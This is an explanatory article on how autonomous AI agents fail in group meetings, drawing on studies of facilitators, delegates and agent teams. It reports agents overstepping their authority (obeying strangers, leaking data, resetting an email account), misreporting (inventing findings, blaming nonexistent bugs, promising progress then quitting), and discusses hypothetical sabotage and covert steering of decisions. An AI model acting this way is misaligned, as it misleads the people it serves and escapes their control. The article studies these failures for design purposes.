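# Failure modes of autonomous AI participants in group deliberation

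## AI participants in group discussion and what counts as failure

An AI participant is a language-model agent that follows a group discussion and can contribute without being asked each time. A language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of writing how to continue a text. It becomes an agent when software turns its output into actions, such as posting in a chat or speaking on a call. Software has transcribed and summarised meetings for years, and during 2026 the large vendors began to let their agents take part in them. Microsoft (2026) now describes the agents in Teams, its conferencing and chat software, as "digital teammates". In November, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, launched a feature that puts Claude on a video call as a visible participant. Gulf News' *Anthropic launches AI that starts working before your meeting ends* reports that Claude can draw up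 plans and timelines during the discussion.

An AI participant can fail in ways that have little to do with groups, such as inventing a fact or leaking a document. The failures that matter most to someone running a meeting are specific to group discussion. An agent that misreads its assignment (the instructions that define its purpose, role and limits) can use up the group's time or lead the group to a worse decision, and the members may still think the discussion went well.

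### How an agent takes part

An AI participant, whether it appears as a name in a chat or a face on a screen, runs in a loop. Software turns the conversation so far into text, puts the assignment before it and sends both to the model. The model has only this text to work from unless the software also supplies documents, images or notes from earlier meetings. In an experiment with AI facilitators, *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) sent the model the full transcript with times, the purpose of the meeting, the list of attendees and the minutes remaining for every message.

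A gate then decides whether the agent speaks or stays silent. It can be a rule, a separate program or the model itself. Alsobay and colleagues' agent posted every 90 seconds and whenever a member addressed it. According to Clubic's *Microsoft Teams prépare une IA qui pourra écouter vos réunions en direct* (2026), a feature that Microsoft was preparing for Teams in July posts in the chat when it detects an unanswered question or signs of confusion. Claude Tag, an Anthropic product that adds Claude to channels in the workplace chat program Slack, at first used a small classifier that judged each new message by itself. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026) illustrates the weakness of this with two engineers chasing one bug. One posted a theory and the other posted evidence for it, but the classifier kept Claude silent both times because neither message asked for anything.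 Now the model reads the wider channel, its own memory and its standing instructions, then replies, starts a longer piece of work, passes the message to work already under way, or says nothing. Anthropic reports that these choices have improved by roughly 30%.

If the gate opens, the model writes a message, which the software posts or converts to speech. The message becomes part of the transcript, so the agent's next turn builds on its own earlier messages as well as everyone else's.

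### Delegate, facilitator, peer agent

A delegate speaks for a person who is absent. TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft Teams, l'avatar IA che potrebbe sostituire i manager* reported that on 3 December 2026 Microsoft demonstrated Ava, an agent that can take an executive's place in a Teams call, with a synthetic voice and a realistic copy of the executive's face. Ava presents slides and uses the company's internal documents to answer questions. Le Café du Geek's *Microsoft Teams* adds that copying a person's appearance requires consent, that the agent must make clear it is artificial, and that Microsoft has announced no release date. Sam Liang, head of the transcription company Otter.ai, built an earlier prototype from the transcripts of thousands of meetings. Inc. Russia reported that the prototype could handle about 90% of routine questions and could message Liang during the meeting when it got stuck,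 for instance on a hiring decision.

A facilitator manages the process of discussion and should not favour any outcome. Microsoft sells an AI facilitator called Facilitator, which checks the meeting invitation for an agenda and asks the participants to set goals if it finds none. It also runs countdown timers and writes up decisions and open questions.

A peer agent contributes views and proposals as a member of the group. Claude Tag is a current example. In the case of the two engineers, it would, without being asked, open a thread, start investigating the bug and bring both of them into the discussion.

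Each role permits a different kind of influence. Research on facilitation separates process interventions, such as keeping time, inviting a quiet member to speak, or summing up, from content interventions, such as recommending an option or bringing in new information. A peer agent's whole job is to contribute content, but a facilitator that does so has stepped outside its role. A delegate may argue for one side if the absent person would have taken that side. Products do not follow these distinctions strictly. Microsoft's Facilitator also searches the web and answers open-ended questions in the meeting chat, so a group that expects only a timekeeper may also receive advice on the topic under discussion.

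### What groups hope an agent will cure

People invite these agents because groups are not very good at using what their members know. Groups tend to settle early on an option that looked good at first, a habit psychologists call groupthink. Some members say little because they leave the effort to others or are nervous about speaking. Discussion tends to focus on facts everyone already knows, and facts known to only one person tend to go unmentioned.

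The hidden profile task, which the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985, lets researchers measure these weaknesses. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla must choose between two offices, North and South. All three know that South has low rent and good parking. North has three advantages of equal weight, but each person knows only one of them.

| | Advantages of North | Advantages of South |
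|---|---|---|
| Ana knows | 1 (near the station) | 2 |
| Ben knows | 1 (room to expand) | 2 |
| Carla knows | 1 (cheaper heating) | 2 |
| Together they know | 3 | 2 |

All three members arrive preferring South, so an immediate vote would be unanimous and wrong. Two of the private facts only make North equal to South, so the group needs to hear all three, and one quiet member can be enough to lose the better option. If each member mentions their private fact with a probability of one half, independently of the others, the group hears all three in one meeting out of eight. Even at a probability of 0.8, it hears all three only about half the time.

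Alsobay and colleagues ran a larger version with 281 groups of five, who had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities for a sporting event. Counting one point for each favourable fact and minus one for each unfavourable fact, the best city, Eldoron, scored 6 and its nearest rival, Myloria, scored 2. But on each member's own sheet, Myloria had 3 points and Eldoron only 1 or 2. Among the groups without any facilitation, only 39% had every member contribute a new fact, and 31% chose Eldoron. A strict count of the facts these groups raised would have led 60% of them to Eldoron, so many chose another city even though they had shared enough evidence to identify the best one. It can be sensible to give some facts more weight than others, but that does not explain why people kept favouring the city they had preferred before the discussion. An agent that only gets people to share more therefore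 addresses only part of the problem, and the AI facilitator in this experiment increased sharing without improving the decisions.

In *Exploring Collaborative GenAI Agents in Synchronous Group Settings*, Johnson, Peralta and colleagues (2025) studied what 25 professionals from six working teams want from such an agent. In two-hour workshops, the teams wore mixed-reality headsets that showed AI agents sitting at their table, and discussed with them whether their city should install street lights with cameras. A language model wrote the agents' words, while a hidden researcher controlled when they spoke in the group discussion. The teams then built their ideal agent out of Lego, and 19 of the 25 participants gave interviews some days later.

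Their hopes closely match the weaknesses. They wanted an agent to challenge groupthink, prompt quieter colleagues and ask the clarifying questions nobody else wants to ask. Some expected people to accept criticism more easily from a machine because they would assume it was all-knowing. They also wanted to keep decisions in human hands, rank the agent below every human member, and be able to switch it off or have it signal and wait before speaking. They formed these expectations after about ten minutes with a staged prototype, so the expectations are good evidence of what teams would accept but weak evidence of how agents behave.

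### Three goals in one meeting

One participant in those workshops feared an agent that would push people to serve "whatever goal the AI has been given" against the team's interests. The worry involves three goals that are easy to confuse: what the group needs, what the agent actually pursues, and what its principal wants. The principal is the person or body that gave the agent its assignment and on whose behalf it acts.

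In an invented example, a committee of Ruth, Omar, Lena and Tomas has 40 minutes to divide $60,000 among a playground, a youth club and repairs to the roof of a community hall. Ruth, who chairs, has added an AI agent and told it to "help the committee reach agreement". Tomas has heard from a builder that the roof may not last the winter, but he has not yet told the others.

Ruth wants a division the committee can defend afterwards, and would like to finish on time. The committee needs to hear about the roof before it decides, even if that leads to an argument and a three-to-one vote. The agent takes its five-word instruction literally and looks for the proposal four people are most likely to accept. An equal split of $20,000 each is a strong candidate because it offends nobody and requires no further facts.

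Here the principal and the group want nearly the same thing, and the agent does something else. But if Ruth privately favours the youth club and tells the agent to steer money there, an agent that obeys has understood its principal perfectly and still works against the committee. Better-worded instructions will not help the other three members in that case, because they need to know whose agent it is.

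### Misreading, inability and sabotage

An agent misreads its goal when it pursues something other than what its principal or the group meant. It may do so competently, which distinguishes goal misreading from lack of ability. Suppose the committee adopts the equal split and the roof leaks in January. An agent that lacked ability might have aimed for a well-informed decision but misheard a repair estimate or lost track of who had spoken. Liang's avatar had faults of this kind. It repeated itself, was slow to follow a change of topic and often gave more information than anyone needed. An agent that had misread its goal would have worked skilfully toward the wrong one, noting every objection, finding the proposal that drew the fewest and offering it just as people were tiring.

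If this were sabotage, the agent would have recognized that Ruth wanted an informed decision and worked against it while appearing to help, perhaps by changing the subject whenever the roof came up.

These failures need different remedies. A more capable model fixes inability but may well make misreading worse, since a better negotiator brings four people to the wrong agreement sooner. Misreading calls for a clearer assignment, or for someone to correct the agent during the meeting. Neither is enough against sabotage, which requires checks that do not depend on the agent's cooperation. One simple test is to ask the agent what it is trying to achieve. An agent that has misread its assignment has no reason to conceal its goal and will probably describe it ("a proposal that all four of you can accept"), which gives Ruth the chance to object. A saboteur would instead give the answer Ruth hopes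 for. The test is rough, because models do not always describe their own behaviour accurately.

Meetings are especially easy to misread because much of their purpose goes unstated. Shawn DuBravac, who runs an advisory firm and uses agents as note-takers, told Quartz that they are good at understanding what people said but miss why they said it. Ruth's instruction also leaves its purpose partly unstated. Any colleague would know that "agreement" meant agreement after a proper discussion, but the instruction doesn't specify that.

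### Lost time and steering

The simpler of the two harms is lost time. Only one participant in a spoken meeting can have the floor (the right to speak) at a time, so the agent's speaking time reduces what the members have left of the committee's 40 minutes. The facilitator that Alsobay and colleagues tested wrote an average of 79 words per message, against 9 for human facilitators. If the committee's agent spoke at that length every 90 seconds, it would deliver 26 messages totaling about 2,050 words. At an ordinary 150 words a minute, that would take nearly 14 minutes, a third of the meeting.

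Written messages take less time because people can skim them, but they still take attention. In *Exploring The Impact Of Proactive Generative AI Agent Roles* (Mukhopadhyay, Salubre and colleagues, 2026), 24 people in groups of four solved digital escape-room puzzles with no agent, with a facilitator agent and with a peer agent. The peer agent sometimes gave a useful hint, but it also interrupted the groups' flow, added to their workload and led some of them to rely on it too much. Groups often ignored the facilitator once its summaries became long, repetitive or badly timed. Six groups are too few to show how common these effects are, but participants did notice them, and lost time is generally a harm that people notice and complain about.

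Steering is a shift in the group's decision that the agent causes, whether or not anyone intended it. It can improve the decision, as when an agent asks Tomas what he knows and the group moves money to the roof as a result. It is harmful when it shifts the group toward a worse decision, or toward one that the group never authorised the agent to promote.

A group can fail in this way without noticing. The committee holds its meeting only once, so it can't compare its division with the one it would have made without the agent. Members' satisfaction with the discussion is also weak evidence that they chose well. In every condition of the city experiment, with or without a facilitator, fewer than a third of the groups chose the best option, yet members reported high success and a productive discussion.

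An agent may also influence a group's decision without making an error that anyone could catch. Some of the professionals whom Johnson and colleagues interviewed thought a shared agent safer than private ones, because a single sceptic could alert everybody to a mistake. That works only if the agent says something false. The committee's agent can call on Omar before Tomas, sum up after twelve minutes as though the options were complete, and observe that an equal split seems to have everyone's support, which by then is true. The four members agree with 25 minutes left, and Tomas, who was waiting for a good moment to mention the roof, decides to leave it until next year.

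## Writing the assignment so that the agent does not misread it

Ruth's agent was told only to "help the committee reach agreement". A new colleague might have been told no more, but would have sat through other meetings and could read Ruth's face. The agent had only the assignment, the transcript and habits from its training, which mostly involved typed requests from one person at a time. Agents have filled in missing context wrongly in four main ways. They have taken a casual remark for an order, pursued something countable instead of the real purpose, obeyed or ignored the wrong person, and got the procedure or the time wrong.

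### A joke taken as an order

In June 2025 the journalist Evan Ratliff began building HurumoAI, a start-up in which every colleague was an AI agent. The agents had names, job titles and memories, and could email, chat and phone. Ratliff says in Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up* that they forgot tasks they had handed out and made up about a tenth of what they reported. In a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* (2026), he says they did nothing until a calendar alert, an email or a Slack message triggered them.

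After some small talk about weekends, Ratliff joked about holding a company retreat. He wrote in Wired that the joke "instantly became a trigger for a series of tasks" (quoted by Tangermann in *Company Run Almost Entirely by AI-Generated Employees Descends Into Chaos*). The agent playing chief technology officer suggested strategy sessions with ocean views. Ratliff left Slack to work, and the agents carried on without him. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents*, reports that they exchanged over 150 messages about venues and dates in two hours and used up $30 of credit. The money hardly matters, but if human colleagues had been in the channel and had taken ten seconds to skim each message, each of them would have lost 25 minutes to an event nobody wanted.

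Accounts differ on how the conversation ended. Rock-Torcivia writes that Ratliff shut the agents down, but Tangermann quotes Ratliff as saying that they had "basically talked themselves to death", having continued until the credit ran out. Ratliff also told Clearer Thinking that such conversations go on for hours until the platform runs out of credits. Ratliff's account deserves more weight because it is first-hand. Telling such agents to stop in the channel where they are talking is unreliable anyway, because any Slack message can be a trigger. A message such as "please drop the offsite" can prompt each agent to acknowledge it, and every acknowledgement can trigger the others.

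The agents treated a remark as a task, and once they had started, they were not told when the task was over. Ratliff has since addressed the second problem by adding instructions that let the agents weigh in on a given conversation only once or twice. Neither Tangermann nor Rock-Torcivia reproduces the instructions the agents had at the time, which matters because Ratliff himself warns that small changes in a prompt alter behaviour a great deal, and that without the prompt an outsider can't tell how much of an AI experiment is staged.

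An agent that acts only on explicit requests avoids this problem but can fail to help when it is needed. Claude Tag's first classifier worked roughly that way, and it did not help the two engineers with the bug. No default suits every group, so the assignment has to state which messages may start a piece of work.

### Something countable in place of the purpose

An agent tends to aim for "agreement" because it can find evidence of it in the transcript. If four people write "fine by me", the agent has that evidence, but the transcript doesn't show whether they would have written the same after hearing about the roof.

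Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how readily agents make this kind of substitution. In the AI Village, a long-running project, the research group AI Digest gives a set of agents a shared goal, a group chat and a computer each. At one point the agents could ask people to do things in the physical world, and the organisers encouraged them to think of uses for this. One agent suggested a scavenger hunt. Within five minutes the plan included buried time capsules, environmental sensors, a story chain across continents and an analytics dashboard. Each addition made sense given the one before it, but the plan became too elaborate and collapsed. Kozobarich also reports an experiment in which the political scientist Andy Hall had agents write a constitution and then make policy recommendations under it. The constitution grew from 200 words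 to nearly 10,000, and the agents spent more time debating procedure than making policy, which Hall had given them incentives to do.

Kozobarich's explanation is that agents have no stable signal that they have achieved an open-ended goal, so they use whatever signal is at hand, such as more documents, messages or checks. Without a stable signal, they can also stop too soon. One agent in the Village repeatedly promised progress and then quit 80 minutes early. The Village is a field site, not a controlled experiment, so we can't tell from it how common these behaviors are. Still, the explanation fits the committee's agent well, since the assignment "help the committee reach agreement" gives it a signal of completion that has very little to do with the roof.

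Ruth could easily replace one stand-in for her real goal with another. "Make sure everyone speaks" sounds better, but four people saying "no objection" would satisfy it. "Make sure everyone shares what they know" is better still, though in the city experiment more sharing did not lead to better decisions.

### Whose word counts

An agent in a meeting receives everyone's words as text and can have trouble handling conflicts between participants. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) attributes this partly to training, in which a model usually serves one user with one objective. The model learns no rule for settling conflicts between several people, so it may favour whoever sounds most assertive or whichever account dominates the conversation. If Lena firmly announces that everybody is ready to vote, the agent may treat that as settled.

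*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a severe test from February 2026 in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents that had email accounts, a shared chat server and wide control of their own machines. Each agent had an owner, and nobody else had authority over it. The agents nonetheless complied with strangers, disclosed sensitive information and misjudged what people intended, who owned what, and how large a response a request deserved. In one case, a researcher who was not the owner asked an agent to keep a password secret and then to delete the email that mentioned it. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so it suggested resetting the whole account. After receiving confirmation, it carried out the reset and lost access to its own mail.

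This agent checked before acting, but with the person making the request, who had no right to approve it. An instruction to "ask if unsure" would have helped only if it also named the owner as the person to ask.

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist and did not estimate how often they occur. Their set-up also went against the security advice for OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents, because OpenClaw is not meant for use by several people at once. An agent in a meeting would be used that way too, however. Ratliff's agents had similar trouble with outsiders. They acted on product suggestions that strangers emailed in, without considering their merit. Anyone could also strike up a false friendship with an agent by pretending to remember a trip together, and the friendship then went into the agent's memory.

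Agents can also be too sceptical. Kozobarich recounts that the Village agents once spent a day looking for a document that one of them had made up. When the organisers told them it did not exist, they took the correction for gaslighting, because their own logs showed that they had been searching for it.

### Procedure and the clock

AI Digest's *Form two teams and debate each other, while one agent judges* describes a week in 2025 when the Village agents had the goal in its title, which looked hard to misread. The agents completed ten debates, some of them well argued, but they kept missing their speaking slots and forfeiting speeches because they had lost track of the timing or were busy preparing on their computers. A 30-second limit was too short for them. On the second day the organiser, Adam, advised them to hold the debates in the chat and stop writing preparatory documents.

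The agents blamed bugs. On the third day Adam repeated the goal and told them that nearly all the bugs they had reported in the past were their own misclicks or misunderstandings. By the last two days the agents had given up debating and were building bug trackers and writing memos to the administrators. They then could not reproduce 48% of the bugs they checked. AI Digest takes this as proof that Adam was right, but the evidence is weaker than that, because real faults can come and go and the figure leaves about half of the bugs unexplained. Even if the platform had been full of bugs, the assignment would still have been to debate. This whole account relies on a summary written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and published by AI Digest, which warns that it may contain inaccuracies.

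The way these agents run helps explain the missed slots. Kozobarich describes a loop in which an agent reads its context, takes one action, such as a click or a message, and starts again. Unlike a person, who would listen for their turn while preparing a speech, an agent halfway through formatting a document has no reason to notice that its turn to speak has come unless the software or the assignment draws its attention to the time.

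During the same week, an outsider emailed the agents in Russian, telling them to start debating. They checked with Adam and refused, correctly, because the outsider had no authority over them. But they kept ignoring the same instruction from the person who did, which shows that telling an agent whom to obey does not ensure that it understands what that person wants.

The procedure in an assignment also includes when to stop. Shapira and colleagues told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it repeatedly replied to messages it had already answered. They spent several days correcting the instruction, first telling the agent to devise its own way of keeping track and finally restricting it to unread messages.

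Newer agents have managed at least the basic procedure. AI Digest's *Discuss, debate, and act on your views* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Village agents held a formal debate about the Pentagon's dealings with AI companies and reached a two-to-one verdict, though coordination failures continued throughout and one agent wrote a separate report on them.

### How often the instructions are at fault

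Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, tried to count the causes of failure in teams of agents. Six experts first read 150 traces, the full logs of a team's work on a task, and noted every kind of failure they saw. The researchers used these notes to draw up a list of 14 kinds of failure in three categories. Three annotators then labelled small batches independently and refined the definitions until they agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). OpenAI's language model o1 then applied the list to 1,642 traces. Its agreement with the human labels was lower, at 0.77.

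The largest category, "system design issues", accounted for 44.2% of the failures. It includes needless repetition of steps (15.7%) and loss of the conversation history (2.8%), which better wording may do little to prevent. The 44.2% is therefore not the share of failures caused by bad instructions, though the category's earlier name, "Specification Issues", could suggest that it is. The earlier name appears in *LumiMAS* (2025), a paper on monitoring teams of agents. The other failures in the category, about a quarter of the total, have more to do with the assignment: not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task (11.8%) and disobeying the role (1.5%). Under a separate heading, Cemri and colleagues attribute another 6.8% to agents that went ahead on a wrong assumption when they should have asked.

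Even that quarter is not entirely the fault of whoever wrote the instructions. The researchers asked ChatDev, a simulated software company, for a word-guessing game with a new word each day, and it produced a program with a fixed list of words. When they explicitly ruled out a fixed list, it produced one again. Changing the agents' roles worked better. The agent playing chief product officer had sometimes ended discussions without the chief executive's consent, and giving the chief executive the last word raised the success rate by 9.4% with the same model and request. Adding a check of the finished program against the overall goal raised it by 15.6%.

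These numbers are out of date, since they come mainly from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and models of that generation, working on programming, mathematics and general assistant tasks with no people in the conversation. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the cause an observer assigns to a failure depends on what that observer thinks the agents should have done, which casts doubt on any such breakdown of failures by cause. Another later paper, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), classifies how communication breaks down when agents deliberate over several rounds and reach a wrong answer.

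Wording still strongly affects what current models do, however. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents built on models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 worked for different principals and held different documents. Every agent that led a task could look up its peers in a directory, but whether it contacted them depended mostly on whether the task named the peer who held the missing document. When it didn't, agents often contacted nobody, and some then reported documents as "not provided" even though a peer had them. The case of Tomas and the roof was similar. An agent that Ruth tells to "ask Tomas, Omar and Lena what they know" is probably more likely to ask than one that she tells to see that the committee is well informed, though the runs didn't include people with reasons to keep quiet.

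### The parts of an assignment

An assignment that guards against these misreadings has seven parts. The table gives each part in words Ruth might use, along with something that could go wrong in the committee's 40 minutes if she leaves it out.

| Part | Ruth's wording | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "The committee must divide $60,000 among the playground, the youth club and the hall roof. It needs a division it can defend next year, made after hearing what each member knows. A three-to-one vote is a good result." | The agent promotes an equal split because nobody objects to it. |
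| Role | "You are the facilitator. Do not propose or favour any division." | The agent reads up on youth clubs and starts arguing for one. |
| Authority | "You may keep time, invite people to speak, and sum up if I ask. Do not contact anyone outside the meeting, create documents or declare a decision made." | Omar wonders aloud what a roof costs, and the agent emails three builders. |
| Sources of instruction | "Take instructions only from me, Ruth, except that any member may tell you to be quiet. Treat jokes, members' suggestions and the text of documents as discussion." | Lena jokes about spending it all on a party, and the agent looks for caterers. |
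| When unsure | "If you cannot tell whether I want something done, or an instruction of mine seems to defeat the purpose, ask me one short question and wait." | Ruth sighs "let's get this over with", and the agent calls a vote. |
| When to stay silent | "At minute 10, ask Omar, Lena, Tomas and me in turn what we know about each project that the others may not. At minute 30, tell us that ten minutes remain. Otherwise speak only if someone addresses you by name." | The agent comments every 90 seconds, or invites Tomas to speak after everyone has made up their mind. |
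| When to stop | "When I close the meeting, post the division and the vote once. Do not answer replies." | Omar writes "thanks, all", and the agent starts a discussion of next steps. |

The sentence about the three-to-one vote describes a result that Ruth would count as a success but that would fail by the measure the agent is likely to adopt, which is agreement. If the assignment only added "and make a good decision", agreement would still be the only thing the agent could recognise in the transcript. The same method works for other proxies for success. For example, a principal who worries about getting too many documents can write that a meeting with no documents at all would be fine.

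The line on uncertainty should let the agent ask for clarification without making it another member who needs looking after. An agent that asks too little acts on guesses, as in the 6.8% of failures that Cemri and colleagues counted. Agents can also ask too much. Those that Shapira and colleagues set up kept asking their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously. In a meeting, every question also takes speaking time from someone else. The line should therefore allow one short question, to a named person, and only about the agent's instructions. If the agent is unsure whether Omar's figure for the playground is right, it can stay silent about it without asking Ruth.

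The two set times work only if the software passes the time to the model, which Ruth should check beforehand. The round of questions at minute 10 is also a kind of proxy for what Ruth wants, because four people can answer "nothing to add" and the agent will still have done what she asked. Naming the three projects makes that answer a little harder to give, because Tomas then has to answer a question specifically about the roof.

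Ruth could keep adding lines, but each new one can conflict with those already there, and Hall's 10,000-word constitution shows where this can lead. She would do better to spend half an hour testing the assignment. She can write a page of invented transcript that includes a joke, an order from someone without authority and an early consensus among tired participants, give it to the agent, and see what it posts. Shapira and colleagues took several days to refine an email instruction whose fault would have shown up in such a test the first time the same message appeared twice.

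### Where wording gives out

The assignment normally stands at the start of the text that the model receives, before the whole conversation. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested what happens when an instruction at the start conflicts with a later one, using nearly 1.9 million replies from 14 models that anyone can download and run. When a policy placed first conflicted with later lines, every model in Alibaba's Qwen family followed the later lines in most cases, while OpenAI's gpt-oss models mostly followed the policy when they acted. One vendor's agent may therefore follow a sentence in Ruth's assignment while another's follows a later instruction that conflicts with it, and Ruth can't tell which will happen by rereading the sentence. This problem is separate from goal drift, the gradual departure from an assignment over a long conversation, which can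 occur without any conflicting instruction.

Ruth also cannot foresee everything. Ratliff found that agents quickly go wrong in situations their instructions do not cover, and that work with other people consists largely of such situations. The line on uncertainty is meant to cover these cases, but it only works if the agent recognises that it is in one, and the agents in the debate week had no doubts about the bugs.

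Limits also get lost when an agent delegates a task to another agent. In the runs that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied, delegating agents frequently dropped, narrowed or broadened their principal's conditions, such as a price ceiling or a requirement for approval. If the committee's agent asks a second agent to look up roofing grants, it may not pass on Ruth's ban on contacting outsiders.

For the most important limits, Ruth should rely on permissions rather than wording. The agent that reset its email account could do so because it had the means. If the software gives the committee's agent no email account, no way to create documents and no power to call on other agents, the agent cannot write to the builders, however badly it misreads Omar. But these permissions limit only actions. The agent must still be able to speak in the meeting, where it can push for an equal split.

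## Sending an agent in place of an absent person

Suppose Tomas is away when the committee divides its $60,000, and he sends a delegate. He has briefed it only on the builder's warning about the hall roof and his own preference for the roof over the playground. Ruth, Omar and Lena will treat whatever it says as coming from Tomas, so its mistakes can harm him as well as waste a few minutes of the group's time.

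### Three judgements at every turn

After each remark, the delegate must judge whether Tomas would speak. An agent that represents nobody can follow a general rule, such as waiting until someone addresses it, but a delegate has to predict a particular person. If Omar remarks that the hall looks good for another few years, he hasn't called on Tomas, but Tomas would certainly answer.

The delegate must also choose the right point to make. Only the builder's warning answers Omar. If the delegate only says that Tomas prefers the roof to the playground, the committee hears his preference without the reason for it.

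An agent speaking for an absent person has to word that person's points without exceeding its authority. Suppose Tomas has told his agent that, according to a builder, the roof may not last the winter. The agent can repeat that. Saying "The roof will fail this winter, and Tomas can get quotes by Friday" would turn a possibility into a certainty and promise work that Tomas never agreed to do.

### A benchmark from real transcripts

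Hu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested the first two judgements in *Meeting Delegate*. They took transcripts of 61 real project meetings, cut them off just before a participant spoke, and had language models decide whether to speak for that person and what to say. Of the 846 resulting cases, someone had called on the participant directly in 31%, and the conversation only implied that it was their turn in 55%. In the rest, the participant joined in unprompted. In a further 294 cases, the model represented somebody who had no part in the exchange, so it should have stayed silent.

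About 60% of the responses touched at least one key point that the real person went on to make. This figure excludes cases in which the model wrongly stayed silent. GPT-4o, the best model overall, spoke in 77% of the 846 cases that called for a response. It touched a key point in 67% of those responses, or about 52% of the 846 cases. It also spoke in 26% of the cases that called for silence. Llama3-70B spoke in 96% of the cases that called for a response, but also in 63% of those that called for silence. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are out of date.

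Roughly 30% of what the agents said came from the briefing but did not match what the real person contributed at that moment. Another 10 to 30%, depending on the model, repeated things already in the transcript. Transcription errors also caused agents to miss questions. When the researchers replaced the participant's name with a similar-sounding word, GPT-4o's response rate to direct questions fell from 94% to 68%. Their instructions to the model include the example of a colleague called Sirui, whose name the software transcribes as "three".

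The test was easier than a real meeting in one respect. Each briefing came from the participant's own remarks in the same transcript, including the contributions the model was supposed to make. Even with those contributions in its briefing, GPT-4o missed every key point in a third of its responses.

### How CAPA decides

Khan, Kirstein and colleagues (2026), in *Speak for Me*, attribute much of this trouble to delegates having to work out what is going on from the raw transcript at every turn. Their system, CAPA, keeps a written record of the meeting instead. In one example, from a recorded meeting about the design of a remote control, someone asks the group whether there are LEDs beneath the buttons. CAPA represents the user-interface designer, whose briefing includes a suggestion to put LEDs around or inside the buttons.

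CAPA's record holds the current topic, the decisions and open questions, each person's stance, the points people have covered, and who has the floor. In this case it shows an open question to the whole group and that nobody has mentioned where the LEDs should go.

A language model then predicts who will speak next, about what, and with what intention. CAPA withholds this prediction from the component that decides whether to speak, and uses it only afterwards to check the system's understanding of the meeting.

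To decide whether to speak, the agent ranks the points in its briefing by relevance, checks which ones somebody has already made, and estimates who is best placed to speak. If another participant scores clearly higher than the designer on that estimate, the agent should stay silent.

If CAPA decides to speak, it first chooses one claim, here that the LEDs could go around the buttons or inside them. A separate step then words the claim in the designer's style, with instructions to add nothing. Choosing the claim first matters because a model that decides and composes at the same time can make a claim that the briefing does not support. In the recording, the designer's next words were "Yeah, around the buttons, or in the buttons even", so the agent had made the right point at the right time. A delegate working from the raw transcript stayed silent because nobody had addressed the designer.

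Once the next few turns are available, one automated judge compares CAPA's forecast with what people did, and another scores the agent's action. A bad forecast suggests that the record was wrong, while a bad action after a good forecast suggests that the agent understood the meeting but chose badly. CAPA then corrects the record and adds advice for its next decision, such as to speak less.

### What the test counted

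Khan and colleagues tested CAPA on 137 recordings from the AMI corpus, in which groups of four play a team designing a remote control. They used the first 60% of each meeting to build a participant's profile and briefing. In the remaining 40%, they found 1,126 occasions when a participant contributed a substantive idea, and gave the delegate five turns to contribute it in the participant's place. For comparison, they tested the same model, GPT-4o, with the same profile and briefing, plus the last 50 turns of raw transcript, but no record.

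"Credited recovery" is the share of occasions when the delegate made the same point as the real participant within the window, without fabricating anything or repeating what the group had already settled.

| Outcome, as a share of occasions | Raw transcript | CAPA |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed silent | 51.4% | 2.5% |
| Spoke and earned credit | 26.1% | 52.2% |
| Spoke without earning credit | 22.5% | 45.3% |

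Fabricated content remained rare, at 0.6% for CAPA and 1.5% for the other delegate. Both delegates earned credit about 54% of the times they spoke (52.2 out of 97.5 for CAPA and 26.1 out of 48.6 for the other). Because CAPA spoke about twice as often, it recovered twice as much of what the real participants had contributed, but it also made twice as many contributions that earned no credit.

Some of those misses would be harmless. Some made the right point only in part or came too late, and others made a different point that the briefing supported. The system flagged the rest as off-topic or repetitive. Still, a group that admits such a delegate should expect nearly one miss for every contribution its absent colleague would have made.

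Khan and colleagues credit the improvement mainly to the written record, but their own comparison on 20 of the meetings suggests that the record helps the agent make the right point, while other parts of the system get it to speak. Without the record and the correction loop, CAPA stayed silent on 10.9% of occasions, compared with 51.4% for the delegate with the raw transcript, but its credited recovery fell from 50.5% to 28.1%. Removing the correction loop alone lowered credited recovery by about four percentage points, but 20 meetings are too few to establish that difference.

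Replacing GPT-4o with Gemini 2.5 Pro raised credited recovery on a set of 20 meetings from 54% to 71%, but also raised off-topic contributions from 5% to 18%.

Two features of the test favor CAPA. On every occasion tested, the real participant soon had something to contribute, so the 2.5% is good evidence that the agent rarely misses its chance to speak but little evidence that it can stay quiet through ten minutes that don't concern its principal. The delegate also had a briefing based on what the participant had said in roughly the first 18 minutes of a half-hour meeting, whereas Tomas's delegate would have only the notes he wrote beforehand.

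### Why a live meeting is harder than a replay

In a replay of a recorded meeting, the participants can't hear the delegate. If it suggests a place for the LEDs one turn early, they still respond to the human designer. If it makes a foolish remark, nobody objects or loses time, and the conversation continues unchanged. CAPA then updates its record from that conversation, so it recovers after every mistake. In a live meeting, people might respond to the foolish remark and then to each other, and the delegate would have to continue from there.

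A replayed conversation also pauses while the agent decides whether to speak. In a sample of 110 such decisions, CAPA's calls to GPT-4o took an average of 17 seconds per decision. A live conversation would often have moved on by then.

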